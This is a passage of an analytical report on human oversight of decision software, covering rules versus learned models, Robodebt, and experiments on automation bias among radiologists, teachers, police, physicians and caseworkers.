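Omissions are harder to detect. An official who has never heard of the exception for recent graduates will find three true statements and no sign that the refusal is wrong. If the applicant's nationality influenced the recommendation, the model can omit this and still write only true statements. An auditor could look for such an influence by changing only the nationality in many test applications and comparing the recommendations.

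## Choosing between rules and learned models

When an agency buys decision software, it also determines what its officials can later check. Suppose a benefit goes to people who earn less than $500 a fortnight, and the agency wants software to find past overpayments. A student earned $1,200 a fortnight in the first half of the year, then earned nothing in the second half and legally claimed the benefit. The tax office has only her income for the whole year, $15,600.

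A business rule divides her annual income by 26 to get a fortnightly average and compares the result with the limit. The official sees "Average income $600. Limit $500. Overpaid." The annual income and the arithmetic are correct, but averaging is a mistake because the law counts what she earned in each fortnight. The official can see that the rule used an average, but will recognise the mistake only if they know the law.

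A model trained on old overpayment cases might show "overpaid, 83%" and list annual income, student status and number of employers as the main reasons. The caseworker can confirm all three facts but can't tell whether the model uses the dates the claimant worked. Only a test with different dates would show that, and caseworkers usually can't run one.

### Where each kind goes wrong

| Failure | What the official can see | What would reveal it |
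|---|---|---|
| Rules: missing exception | A trace in which every line is true | Knowing that the exception exists |
| Rules: misread statute | The agency's reading of the law | Knowing the statute itself |
| Rules: wrong input | The figure that the software used | The original document |
| Rules: too many interacting rules | A long trace with plausible steps | Test cases that combine the rules |
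| Model: skewed data | Advice that may not fit the file | A comparison of many similar cases |
| Model: unusual case | Ordinary-looking advice and score | Knowing that past cases were different |
| Model: changed circumstances | Advice that matches older decisions | Knowing what changed, and when |

A wrong input is the only failure in the table that an official without special knowledge can find in a single file. Wrong inputs cause errors in learned models as well as in rules.

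Janssen and colleagues list complexity as a typical risk of business rules because a large set of rules is hard to understand, check for conflicts and adapt. For example, one rule might exempt students from the income limit, another might end student status for anyone who works over 20 hours a week, and a third might ignore holiday jobs. Each rule can be correct alone, but together they can still produce a wrong result for a student who works full-time in August. Ten yes-or-no conditions can combine in 1,024 ways, and probably nobody has checked every combination.

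Programmers can make a rule system stop and refer the case to a person when no rule fits. A learned model normally returns an answer for any case, including one unlike everything in its training data. It also keeps applying old patterns after circumstances change. If legislators raise the income limit from $500 to $650, someone can edit one number in a rule. A model that learned the old limit from past decisions may need retraining, and at first there are no decisions under the new law to train it on.

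The two kinds of software therefore need different reviewers. A lawyer can find a misread statute by reading the rule before the agency applies it to anyone, while detecting skewed data usually requires statistics on many decisions.

### Rudin's argument

Some learned models, such as short points systems, are simple enough to read in full. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin (2018) argues for using such models in high-stakes decisions. She objects to the usual alternative of building a black box, a model whose workings people cannot follow, and adding explanations afterwards. She expects this to perpetuate bad practice. A readable model's formula shows exactly how it computed its output, which an added explanation may only approximate.

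*Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) describes her proposal as a burden of proof, under which nobody should use a black box for a decision that deeply affects lives without first proving that no interpretable model has similar accuracy. The paper predicts that black boxes would rarely or never qualify if governments enacted this.

A readable model may be less accurate, though sometimes the loss is tiny. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) built two formulas to predict flat prices, one using two features and the other using eight, and found them almost equally accurate. Both formulas were simple, however, and the loss could be larger for predictions from photographs or free text. How much accuracy an agency should give up for a readable model depends on what its officials do with that model.

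Suppose a black box gives right advice in 920 of 1,000 cases and a readable model in 880. There are two possible answers, and officials reject 2% of the right advice from either. If *a* is the share of advice that is right, and *H* and *F* are again the detection and false override rates, then

share of correct decisions = *a*(1 − *F*) + (1 − *a*)*H*

| Adviser | Right advice | Errors caught | Correct decisions |
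|---|---|---|---|
| Black box | 920 | 20% | 918 |
| Readable model, checked carefully | 880 | 60% | 934 |
| Readable model, checked hastily | 880 | 30% | 898 |

The readable model is less accurate than the black box, but it leads to better decisions when officials check the advice carefully. When they check hastily, the black box leads to better decisions, even though officials catch a larger share of the readable model's errors. The readable model would do better only if they caught more than 46% of its errors, over twice the rate for the black box. Rudin's proposal may still be right for other reasons, such as letting outsiders examine the model, but experiments are needed to test whether it improves decisions.

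### Do people correct a readable model more often?

In four online experiments, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues asked 3,800 people to estimate the prices of New York flats with a model's help. Some saw the formula, which added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot, while others saw only the predicted price. For ordinary flats, people followed the simple, visible formula no more closely than a hidden one with eight features, although following it more closely would have made their estimates more accurate.

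The researchers also included a flat with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The formula added $700,000 for the two extra bathrooms, which made the prediction far too high. The formula showed the cause of the error, yet people who saw it corrected the prediction less than people who saw only the predicted price. A second experiment, with prices scaled down to typical American levels, gave the same result.

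The researchers had invented this flat, so it had no true price, but people who worked without a model valued it lower. For a real flat with one bedroom and two bathrooms, people who saw the formula also estimated the sale price less accurately than those who did not.

Too many numbers may have distracted people from the flat itself. When a message pointed out the unusual combination of rooms, people corrected the model more, and there was no longer a clear difference between those who saw the formula and those who did not. The difference was also absent when people had priced all the flats before they encountered the model. The researchers suggest hiding a model's workings until the user asks for them.

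The researchers also mention using the visible formula to work out which flats it would overprice. Reading the formula helped them find the error, but they were testing the model and had time to think about how it treated bathrooms in general.

The Dutch immigration experiment did not isolate the effect of seeing a rule, but *Evaluating XAI* (van der Waa, Nieuwburg and colleagues, 2021) kept the advice the same across groups. People without diabetes imagined having it and chose insulin doses with a computer's advice. One group saw the rule behind each recommendation, another saw two similar past situations, and a third saw no explanation.

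In a first experiment with 45 people, those who saw rules were better at naming the factor that determined the advice, and felt they understood the system better. But they were no better at predicting its advice in new situations.

Another 45 people then used a system that was right two-thirds of the time. Its errors came from incorrect thresholds. For example, it advised a higher dose only above 31°C, when the correct limit was 26°C. A rule explanation therefore showed the incorrect threshold, and people could learn that it was wrong from 18 practice rounds with feedback. Both kinds of explanation made people follow the advice more often, but neither significantly increased the number of correct decisions.

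The researchers conclude that explanations persuaded people to follow even wrong advice. They published only how often people followed the advice overall. But each question had two possible answers, so if the rate of following advice rose by more than accuracy did, people must have followed wrong advice more often. This probably happened, because the accuracy gains were small. The result for rules is weak because it was barely significant (*p* = 0.049), and only after the researchers excluded one participant who had followed the advice just a third of the time.

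Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026) found a more encouraging result in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, which tested a learned model with an intermediate step that people can read. A concept bottleneck model first detects features that people can recognise, then calculates its prediction from those features alone. For emails that might be fraudulent, the features included "time pressure" and "reply request", so a person could check each one against the text.

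When the model misjudged an email, people who saw its features were right 68% of the time, compared with 55% of those who saw only the verdict. The overall scores imply that both groups accepted about 87% of the correct verdicts, so seeing the features did not simply make people more suspicious of every verdict. Sensitivity, the ability to tell correct verdicts from wrong ones, rose from about 1.3 to 1.6 when calculated from these averages. If officials caught wrong advice at the same rates and rejected 2% of correct advice, they would make as many correct decisions with a readable model that was right 88.5% of the time as with a black box that was right 92% of the time.

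That result comes from a single study in which each participant saw only two wrong verdicts. In a second study, people had to tell two species of sparrow apart, and showing them the features did not significantly help when the model was wrong.

Some participants could also change a feature and see the verdict update. About a third of them never did, and the rest mostly changed features that the model had got wrong. In the sparrow study, people who used this option did better than those who saw only the verdict, but they may have been more diligent to begin with. An agency that pays for such an option should expect many of its staff not to use it.

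People may do better after practice with a model's mistakes. In *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?*, Kruschel, Rosenberger and colleagues (2026) gave 42 people a readable model of bicycle rentals that had deliberately been trained on too little data. Its curves wrongly showed, for instance, demand rising in strong wind. After 16 practice predictions with feedback, participants' predictions were off by 99 rentals on average, compared with 121 for the model alone. They correctly identified where the model was most wrong 33% of the time, about twice the rate of guessing. Every participant saw the curves, so the improvement may have come more from the feedback, or from knowing that people don't like cycling in strong wind.

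Readability can also make people reject good advice. In a 2024 study by Altintas, Seidmann and colleagues, *The Effect of Interpretable Artificial Intelligence on Repeated Managerial Decision-Making under Uncertainty*, people ordered bread for an imaginary shop with help from an algorithm that earned more than at least 90% of them did. Those who knew little about the algorithm took its suggestion in 45.2% of rounds, compared with 35.7% for those who received a full account of its purpose and steps. The researchers suspect that seeing the calculation made people think they could do it better themselves. For an agency, this would raise *F*, which the permit and benefit examples held at 2% for convenience.

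### What a confidence score can and cannot replace

A black box has no rules to show, but its developers can display a confidence score. The score is calibrated if it matches how often the advice is right. For example, about 90% of recommendations with a score of 90% should be correct. An agency can test this by taking past recommendations whose correct answers it now knows, grouping them by score and checking what share were right in each group.

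A calibrated score helps officials decide where to spend their time. If 200 of 1,000 recommendations have a score of 70% and the other 800 have 95%, the agency should expect about 60 errors among the 200 and 40 among the 800. Officials who checked only the lower-scoring fifth would see 60% of the errors.

They would see none of the other 40 wrong recommendations. Each has the same 95% score as the 760 right ones, so the score gives no reason to open its file rather than another. The better the score works overall, the more reasonable it seems to leave such cases unchecked.

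The same 95% can also hide a group for which the model is much less accurate. Suppose 720 of the 800 cases are ordinary, and the advice is right in 97% of them. The other 80 concern students who worked for part of the year, and the advice is right in 77% of those. The overall error rate is still 5%, but it is 23% for the students, and the agency will find this out only if it thinks to test that group separately.

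Calibration alone does not make a score useful. A model that scores every case at 90% and is right in 90% of them is perfectly calibrated, but its scores don't help anyone choose which cases to check. Scores can also go out of date. If the law changes, a model may keep recommending refusals under the old limit, with scores as high as before, until someone tests it on new cases.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues propose a separate program that warns the user when a case may be an outlier. Such warnings could catch some confident errors, because a model can give a high score to a case unlike any in its training data.

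### Robodebt

The student is invented, but the Australian government did average incomes this way from 2015 to 2019 to claim money back from welfare recipients, in a scheme known as Robodebt. According to The Daily Aus' *‘Crude and cruel’*, the system compared the fortnightly incomes people had reported with their annual income from tax returns, and issued debt notices without human oversight. A lawyer quoted in IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* noted that it was technically not an AI system.

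Averaging works only for someone whose pay is the same all year. Peter Whiteford, who wrote a report for the public inquiry into the scheme, pointed out in The Conversation that steady pay is unlikely for people without standard full-time hours, and especially for students, whose academic year does not match the tax year.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) found that the proposed use of income averaging was "inconsistent with social security legislation" (quoted in the law journal LSJ). Officials had averaged incomes before, but rarely, and usually with the recipient's agreement and other information that made the result more reliable. Robodebt used averaging without those safeguards. Mortgage Business reports that the scheme raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people.

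The rule was about as easy to understand as a rule can be. Anyone who could divide by 26 could reproduce a debt, and a trace would have shown only true figures and correct arithmetic. An official would have needed payslips for each fortnight to see the error in a particular case. The recipients knew when they had worked, so they were much better placed to object than anyone reading the trace.

According to a summary of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, the scheme faced heavy public criticism by the end of 2016, but the government kept raising debts based solely on averaged income until November 2019. It later reduced all debts based on averaging to zero. The case shows that a readable rule can stay in use for years even when it is wrong and widely criticised. Because nobody reviewed the individual notices, we can't tell from Robodebt how often caseworkers would have caught the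 mistake.

A learned model might have avoided this if developers had trained it on carefully investigated cases, where it could have picked up that students with part-year jobs seldom owed anything. If they had trained it on Robodebt's own notices, it would have repeated the error, and lawyers would have had no written averaging rule to challenge. Information Age reports that the Commission recommended opening business rules and algorithms to "independent expert scrutiny".

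### How an agency should choose

Rules suit areas where the law is precise and changes often, because staff can update the rules on the day a new law takes effect. A learned model makes more sense where past cases are still a good guide to new ones.

Rules are the better choice for handling exceptions as long as someone can list them, but a longer list means more combinations to test. Switching to a learned model because the list is long is risky, since the model has the least data on rare cases. Janssen and colleagues think a combination of algorithms would probably work better than one alone. For example, rules could apply the income limit while a learned model flags unusual files for closer reading.

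A model can hardly be better than the decisions it learned from, and an agency may not know how good those were. The agency can find out by having experienced officials decide a random sample of old cases again, without seeing the original outcomes. If the officials disagree with many of the old decisions, the agency should not train a model on those decisions, however many it has.

The agency should measure how long checking takes its own staff under their normal workload. A trace that takes two minutes to compare with the documents has little value in an office that allows one minute per case. If officials will not have time to check, the agency should give more weight to how accurate the software is without them.

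Finally, the software's errors should fall mostly on cases that officials are likely to get right. Suppose officials working alone get 20% of cases wrong. One system is wrong in 10% of cases, and officials would get all of those wrong too. Another is wrong in 12%, but officials would get only a quarter of those wrong. Even if officials always chose correctly between their own answer and the software's, they would be right in at most 90% of cases with the first system and 97% with the second, although the first is more accurate on its own. An agency can estimate how much the errors overlap before buying a system by having officials decide a few hundred cases without advice, establishing the correct answers and running both systems on the same cases.

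## Why experienced professionals still miss errors

Suppose an official who has handled student benefits for twenty years sees the software's recommendation: "Average income $600. Limit $500. Overpaid." The official knows that the law counts what the student earned in each fortnight, but may not know that the software averages annual income and so goes wrong for people who work only part of the year. Long service teaches officials about their field, but they learn how the system fails only if they find out which earlier recommendations were wrong.

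The Dutch immigration experiment could not separate the two, because it counted participants as "experienced" if they had once applied for a permit themselves. Experiments with working professionals give a better idea of what experience adds and why it often isn't enough.

### Less checking after reliable advice

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. The radiologists believed that the suggested ratings came from a new AI product, but the researchers had made them up. The first ten suggestions were all right, to build trust. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. Sánchez gives the share of mammograms that the radiologists rated correctly:

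| Radiologists | Suggestion right | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group misrated more than half of the mammograms that came with a wrong suggestion. Some of these images may have been harder to rate even without a suggestion. The ratings had no consequences, and real products err less often than the experiment's 12 times in 40. Everyone saw the ten right suggestions first, so the experiment can't show how much they contributed to the errors. They were weak evidence of accuracy, because a system that errs in a quarter of cases has about a 6% chance of getting ten in a row right.

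Eye tracking gives more direct evidence that people check less. Sánchez describes a study in which ten readers from Britain's breast-screening service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. When the AI failed to mark a cancer, the median share of cancers readers found fell from 71% to 39%. According to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, readers also spent less time looking in these cases. The size of the drop is uncertain because the study had ten readers and a test set full of errors, but it looks like a classic omission error.

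Experienced professionals can spend less time on a case without becoming less accurate. Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025), in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, had nine radiologists look for aneurysms, bulges in an artery wall, on 20 brain scans. The three most experienced took 118 seconds per scan with AI and 154 without it, and were about as accurate either way. However, the researchers chose the scans to test false alarms, which, unlike misses, draw attention to the spot that needs checking. Many of the radiologists worried little about misses because they assumed that the makers had designed the software to miss very little, and the scans gave them little chance to test that assumption.

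Relying on AI may also weaken the skills that professionals built through experience. In a Polish study that Sánchez reviews, 19 experienced endoscopists found adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of the colonoscopies they did without AI in the three months before their clinics introduced it. In the three months after, they found adenomas in 22.4% of the colonoscopies they did without AI. The patients may have differed between the two periods, so this is only early evidence of a decline in skill. If the decline is real, doctors may be less skilled without AI than their years of practice suggest.

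### The apparent source of the advice

*Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) tested 1,339 Greek teachers on an error that took almost no expertise to find. Each teacher saw a student's exercise with five answers, a list stating which answers were right, and a proposed grade of 5 out of 10. In the harsh version, four answers were right, so the fair grade was 8. In the lenient version, one answer was right, so the fair grade was 2. The researchers told teachers, at random, that either a colleague or an AI had proposed the 5.

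A teacher who kept the 5 would have been three points away from the fair grade. The average distances were:

| Proposed grade | From a colleague | From an AI |
|---|---|---|
| Too harsh | 1.38 | 1.58 |
| Too lenient | 1.93 | 1.81 |

When the grade was too harsh, the AI label increased the remaining error by 0.20 points, or 14%. The estimate rises to 0.30 points, or 22%, after adjusting for differences between the teachers. When the grade was too lenient, the label made no clear difference. Goulas and colleagues conclude that teachers defer more to a strict AI than to a strict colleague.

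The AI label may instead have led teachers to grade slightly lower without making them any worse at noticing errors, which would fit these figures about as well. Lower grades are further from an 8 and closer to a 2, which matches the direction of both estimates (0.30 points further away and 0.11 points closer). The second estimate is so imprecise that the true effect could also be 0.30 points.

The researchers also asked teachers what they thought of whoever had proposed the grade. In the harsh version, perceived ability accounted for 73% of the label's effect and perceived responsibility for 47%, which add up to more than 100% because the two overlap. Teachers gave these ratings after grading, so they may have been justifying the grades they had just given. The paper also contradicts itself. It attributes the ability result to teachers thinking the AI more competent than the colleague, but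 reports elsewhere that they rated the human grader as more able in both versions. This makes it hard to accept that faith in the AI's competence caused the effect.

The teachers had about 20 years of experience on average, and the label's effect did not vary significantly with experience. In the harsh version, the effect was clear among teachers who were under 51, had a postgraduate degree, taught humanities or felt confident with technology, but unclear among the others. The differences between these groups are uncertain, but there is no sign that being comfortable with technology helped teachers correct the AI.

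Most of the error remained whichever label teachers saw, so much of the problem seems to be deference to any proposed grade. Similarly, in an experiment that Sánchez cites, the same wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy about equally whether it was attributed to an AI or to a human expert.

### Advice that matches a first impression

Professionals are more likely to accept advice that agrees with what they already think. In *‘Just like I thought’*, Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen (2023) asked 124 Dutch police officers where they would go to help catch fleeing suspects. Each scenario offered two locations, and interviews with other officers had established which one would seem right. After a cash machine robbery, for example, the location near the motorway would seem right because such robbers usually escape in fast cars. A mock AI recommended one of the two locations at random.

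Officers trusted the recommendation 0.38 points more on a scale from 1 to 7 when it matched the expected professional judgement. Adding an explanation had no clear effect. Officers who trusted a recommendation more were slightly more likely to follow it. Each extra point of trust was associated with about 27% higher odds of following it, so a 0.38-point difference corresponds to only about 10% higher odds.

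Selten and colleagues argue that officers may therefore correct faulty advice that contradicts what they know, but may also ignore good advice that contradicts their prejudices. The experiment cannot show how often either happens, because neither location was correct.

It can be reasonable to trust advice more when it agrees with one's own judgement. Suppose an official and the software each get 80% of two-option cases right, and their mistakes are independent. They are both right in 64% of cases and both wrong in 4%. When they agree, they are therefore right about 94% of the time, and when they disagree, each is right half the time.

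But if the software learned from the decisions of officials like this one, it and the official will more often be wrong on the same cases. If both are wrong in 12% of cases instead of 4%, their agreement is right only 86% of the time, yet the official will find it just as reassuring as before. A long-serving official may even have made some of the decisions that the software learned from.

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc studied what they call selective adherence, a related tendency to follow advice more readily when it fits a stereotype about the person concerned. They found it among members of the public, but not in their later experiment with civil servants.

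### Outcomes that hide the error

Professionals could learn how a system fails by seeing what happens after they follow its advice. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested this with 105 physicians with an average of 13 years of experience. For each of 60 fictitious patients, the physicians decided whether to give a new drug and immediately learned whether the patient recovered. An AI had labelled half of the patients as highly sensitive to the drug and half as having low sensitivity. The labels were worthless because 70% of patients in both groups recovered with the drug and 20% recovered without it.

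Physicians gave the drug to 89% of the patients labelled highly sensitive and to 56% of the others. Afterwards, they rated its effectiveness at 69.5 out of 100 for the first group and 51 for the second. The correct rating was 50 for both groups (70% minus 20%).

The physicians' own choices helped to hide the error. The published averages imply that a typical physician saw roughly this:

| | Labelled highly sensitive | Labelled low sensitivity |
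|---|---|---|
| Patients treated | 26.8 | 16.7 |
| Recovered with treatment | 18.8 | 11.7 |
| Patients not treated | 3.2 | 13.3 |
| Recovered without treatment | 0.6 | 2.7 |
| All recoveries | 19.4 of 30 (65%) | 14.4 of 30 (48%) |

Patients labelled highly sensitive recovered more often, but only because physicians treated more of them. Physicians had to compare recovery rates among treated patients alone to see that the label was worthless.

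Physicians also left only about three of the "highly sensitive" patients untreated, too few to tell how many would have recovered without treatment. This may be why their rating for that group, 69.5, was so close to the recovery rate with treatment. They left about 13 of the other patients untreated, and their rating for those patients was almost exactly right.

In a second experiment, the drug did nothing for either group, but Vinas and colleagues report that physicians again trusted the labels and failed to realise this. The researchers had earlier found the same pattern among anonymous internet users, so medical training does not seem to have helped much. But the drug and the disease were invented, so physicians could not draw on their knowledge of the field and had to rely on the outcomes alone.

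Officials usually get less feedback than these physicians did. If software labels a visitor as likely to overstay and the official refuses the visa, nobody finds out whether that person would have gone home. The official does learn about some visa holders who overstayed. Over the years, an official can therefore get better at noticing wrong recommendations to grant visas while learning almost nothing about wrong recommendations to refuse them.

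### Anchoring and time pressure

People's estimates tend to move towards a number they have already seen, which psychologists call anchoring. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, measured this in 28 pathology professionals, 15 of whom had more than 15 years of experience. The participants estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, then did so again at least two weeks later with an AI's estimate on the screen. Both times, half of the images came with a ten-second countdown to add time pressure.

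A sample needs about 25% tumour cells for a common genetic test, so the researchers counted an estimate as correct if it was on the right side of 25%. In 67 of the 560 assisted estimates, the professionals moved their estimate across the 25% line to agree with the AI. They corrected a mistake in 29 of these cases and abandoned a correct answer in the other 38 (negative consultations).

Rosbach and colleagues put automation bias at about 7%, or 38 of 560 cases. But the 560 include cases where the AI was right or the professional was already wrong, so nobody could have been misled in them. The rate among the remaining cases must be higher. On the other hand, no one repeated the task without AI. A pathologist who estimates 27% one day might well estimate 23% two weeks later, so some of the 38 switches to a wrong answer could have happened anyway.

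The AI still made the estimates more accurate on average. The average error fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without the countdown and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it. The professionals gave the AI's figure nearly as much weight as their own first estimate. For a given first estimate, an AI figure 20 points higher raised the final estimate by about 8 points without the countdown and 10 points with it.

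Giving an adviser this much weight can be sensible, since the average of two independent estimates is often more accurate than either. It does harm when people don't recognise that the adviser is wrong. The professionals here gave poor AI estimates less weight than good ones, but still moved their own estimates towards them.

Time pressure did not make negative consultations more common, as there were 19 with the countdown and 19 without it. The final estimates in those cases were further from the truth with the countdown (27.8 points compared with 19.4), but with so few cases and such varied errors, this could easily be chance. People also relied more on the AI when they were short of time, and the evidence for this is clearer. A queue of files may affect people differently from a ten-second clock, especially if they can choose which cases to hurry.

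More experienced professionals relied less on the AI. On a scale from 0 (ignoring the AI's figure) to 1 (adopting it), people with more than 15 years of experience were estimated to score about 0.18 lower than those with less than five, though only two participants had less than five. Participants who were more confident in their unaided estimates also relied on the AI slightly less. But the scale counts movement towards right and wrong figures alike, so a low score can reflect either good judgement or stubbornness.

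### When experience does protect people

Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025) make it possible to distinguish the two in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*. They compared 40 qualified radiographers with 54 students. They assigned each participant three sets of X-rays of arms or hands, and participants judged whether there was an abnormality, before and after seeing an AI's heatmap and verdict. The AI did poorly on these images, with 12 of its 21 verdicts correct.

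When the AI was wrong, its feedback reduced the students' accuracy by 9.6 percentage points and the radiographers' by 4.3. When the AI was right, its feedback raised accuracy by 13.0 points for students and 14.7 for radiographers. Students also said more often that the AI's verdict had changed their minds (32.7% compared with 19.3%). Together, these results suggest that the radiographers were better at choosing when to follow the AI.

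Sensitivity follows the same pattern in both experiments, as calculated here from their published figures. Radiologists in the mammogram experiment could reject a wrong suggestion and still choose another wrong rating, so their figures for wrong advice are minimums for how often they rejected it.

| | Right advice rejected | Wrong advice rejected | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student radiographers | 42% | 49% | 0.2 |
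| Qualified radiographers | 30% | 56% | 0.7 |
| Inexperienced radiologists | 20% | at least 20% | at least 0 |
| Moderately experienced radiologists | 19% | at least 25% | at least 0.2 |
| Very experienced radiologists | 18% | at least 46% | at least 0.8 |

In both experiments, the more experienced groups rejected more of the wrong advice without rejecting more of the right advice, so experience seems to have made them better at telling the two apart rather than more suspicious in general. The evidence on radiographers is thin, with only 92 final decisions on wrong advice, and Rainey and colleagues found no statistically significant difference in accuracy between the groups. Many participants also viewed the X-rays on their phones, which probably made it harder for the radiographers to use their skills.

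Experience appeared to help more in the aneurysm experiment. Of 30 spots that the AI falsely marked, the inexperienced radiologists confidently judged 19 to be normal without AI, but only 7 when they saw its marks. The very experienced radiologists confidently judged 19 to be normal both times. But the AI also helped the inexperienced group find all of the real aneurysms, up from 69%. They apparently became more willing to accept whatever the AI marked, whether it was right or wrong. With only three people in each group, one unusually careful expert could have made a large difference.

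Whether experienced professionals catch wrong advice also depends on the kind of error, so the same training can make them sensitive to errors on one task but not on another. A specialist who examines a marked spot can often see that it is a harmless loop in the blood vessel. How suspicious a breast image looks is more a matter of degree, so a suggested rating that is slightly off may seem defensible.

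Studies can also disagree when the professionals in them are equally good at telling right advice from wrong. Imagine two groups of experts who both have a sensitivity of 1.5 but differ in response tendency:

| | Response tendency | Wrong advice rejected | Right advice rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reluctant to object | 1.0 | 40% | 4% |
| Quick to object | −0.3 | 85% | 33% |

In a study of the first group, experts would miss 60% of errors, while in a study of the second they would reject a third of the good advice. Researchers might call the first result automation bias and the second distrust of algorithms, although the groups differ only in how readily they accept advice.

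In some settings, people use algorithmic advice too little. Agarwal and colleagues' online participants overrode a confident AI too often, and the doctors with access to GPT-4 did far worse than the model alone. An agency whose experienced staff accept errors in one task should not assume that they trust software too much in every task. The teachers' experiment cannot show whether they trusted the software too much or too little in general, because every proposed grade was wrong and no teacher had the chance to override a correct one.

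### Learning how the system fails

Doctors can recognize sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, but that did not tell them how well a computer program predicted it. According to Sánchez, hundreds of American hospitals adopted the program, the Epic Sepsis Model, before anyone had evaluated it independently. A later check of 38,455 hospital stays found that the model missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and that about 88% of its alerts were false. Doctors saw the alerts one patient at a time, so they could not calculate either figure.

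Caseworkers have the same difficulty. Suppose software always gives wrong advice on a type of case that makes up one in 200. A caseworker who decides 1,000 cases a year will see about five of them. If the caseworker misses the errors, and one in five later comes to light through an appeal, the caseworker will hear about one a year. The caseworker can easily dismiss that error as bad luck, and a software update may change the pattern before a second comes to light.

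An office with 50 such caseworkers would hear about 50 of these errors a year, enough for someone to notice what the cases have in common. But this works only if the office collects the successful appeals in one place and records what the software advised in each. Otherwise each caseworker may remember one odd case without knowing that the others have seen similar ones.

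## Training, warnings and required independent judgement

An office that collects its successful appeals can show caseworkers which cases the software gets wrong. This is one form of training, but the same word also covers a lecture on AI, a report on an official's past overrides and a course in immigration law. Suppose again that the software refuses a recent graduate because nobody wrote the lower salary threshold for graduates into its rules. Each kind of training would teach the official something different:

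| Training | What the official learns | Step it should improve |
|---|---|---|
| General AI literacy | Software can miss exceptions | Opening the file |
| Practice with the system's actual failures | This software often gets graduates wrong | Choosing what to check |
| Feedback on one's own overrides | Which of my past objections were right | Deciding whether to reject |
| Instruction in the field itself | Graduates qualify at a lower salary | Recognising the error |

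Officials do not learn about the graduate threshold from a lecture on AI, and a law course gives them no reason to open a file that looks settled. In an invented example, an official who opens 40% of such files and knows the exception half the time would catch 20% of the errors. Doubling either figure would raise this to 40%, and doubling both would raise it to 80%.

### Courses in AI literacy

In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues (2025) tested 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically. Each physician diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendation for each one. Half the physicians, chosen at random, received unaltered recommendations. The other half received recommendations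 for the same number of cases, but the researchers had put errors into three of them.

| | Error-free advice | Errors in three of six cases |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% |
| Correct first-choice diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% |

If the errors did not affect how physicians handled the other three cases, they correctly diagnosed only about 62% of the cases with wrong advice. The advice was optional, and NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of participants consulted it, so the errors probably reduced accuracy more among those who read them. The trial's protocol, *Trust or Verify?*, describes the errors as subtle but says trained doctors should be able to identify them.

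The trial shows that wrong advice misleads people who have taken such a course. Because there was no untrained group, it cannot show whether the course had an effect. Untrained physicians might have diagnosed 62% of those cases correctly, or only 40%.

In an earlier trial by the same group, *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, all 58 physicians who finished had taken a course, so the trial did not compare trained with untrained people either. The researchers randomly gave some of the physicians access to a language model. Those with access scored 71.4% on diagnostic reasoning, and those without it scored 42.6%.

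The trained physicians in Pakistan gained much more from using the model than the doctors in the trial reported in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), whose scores rose by only two points with access to GPT-4. The course may not explain this difference, because the physicians in Pakistan scored much lower without the model and so had far more room to improve. The model alone also scored 11.5 points higher than the trained physicians who used it. They would have done better by copying its answers, so their large gain is weak evidence that they could catch its mistakes.

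Hayden, Blanco and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, tested a shorter course. They gave 185 medical students a lecture on what AI can and cannot do, then a case to diagnose before and after consulting a chatbot. Accuracy improved for 65 students and got worse for 26. Both groups rated the chatbot as more influential than the remaining students did, so they seem to have known that it had changed their minds but not whether the change was for the better. Because every student had heard the lecture, this study also leaves open whether the training helped.

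Chiang and Yin (2022), in *Exploring the Effects of Machine Learning Literacy Interventions on Laypeople's Reliance*, studied how teaching members of the public about machine learning affects their reliance on it. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) cites their work as evidence that AI literacy affects how much people trust and rely on AI. An agency needs to know whether training leads people to stop relying on wrong advice only, or on correct advice too.

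### Practice with the system's failures

*Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008) compared warning people that an automated aid can fail with also letting them see it fail. Engineering students supervised a spacecraft's simulated life-support system. The aid sounded an alarm when something broke, named the fault and recommended a repair. The students first practised finding faults by hand for up to four hours. The researchers then warned all of them that the aid could fail and they should cross-check it. During training, about half of the students also saw the aid miss two of ten faults.

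In the test that followed, the aid handled nine faults correctly and then failed to report the tenth. Of the students who had only heard the warning, 80% missed this fault, compared with 18% of those who had experienced failures during training. The groups were tiny (the percentages fit eight people out of ten and two out of eleven), but chance alone would rarely produce such a gap. When the aid missed another fault later in the session, 22% of the first group and 18% of the second missed it too. The first group had apparently learned about as much from one real failure as the second had from the special training.

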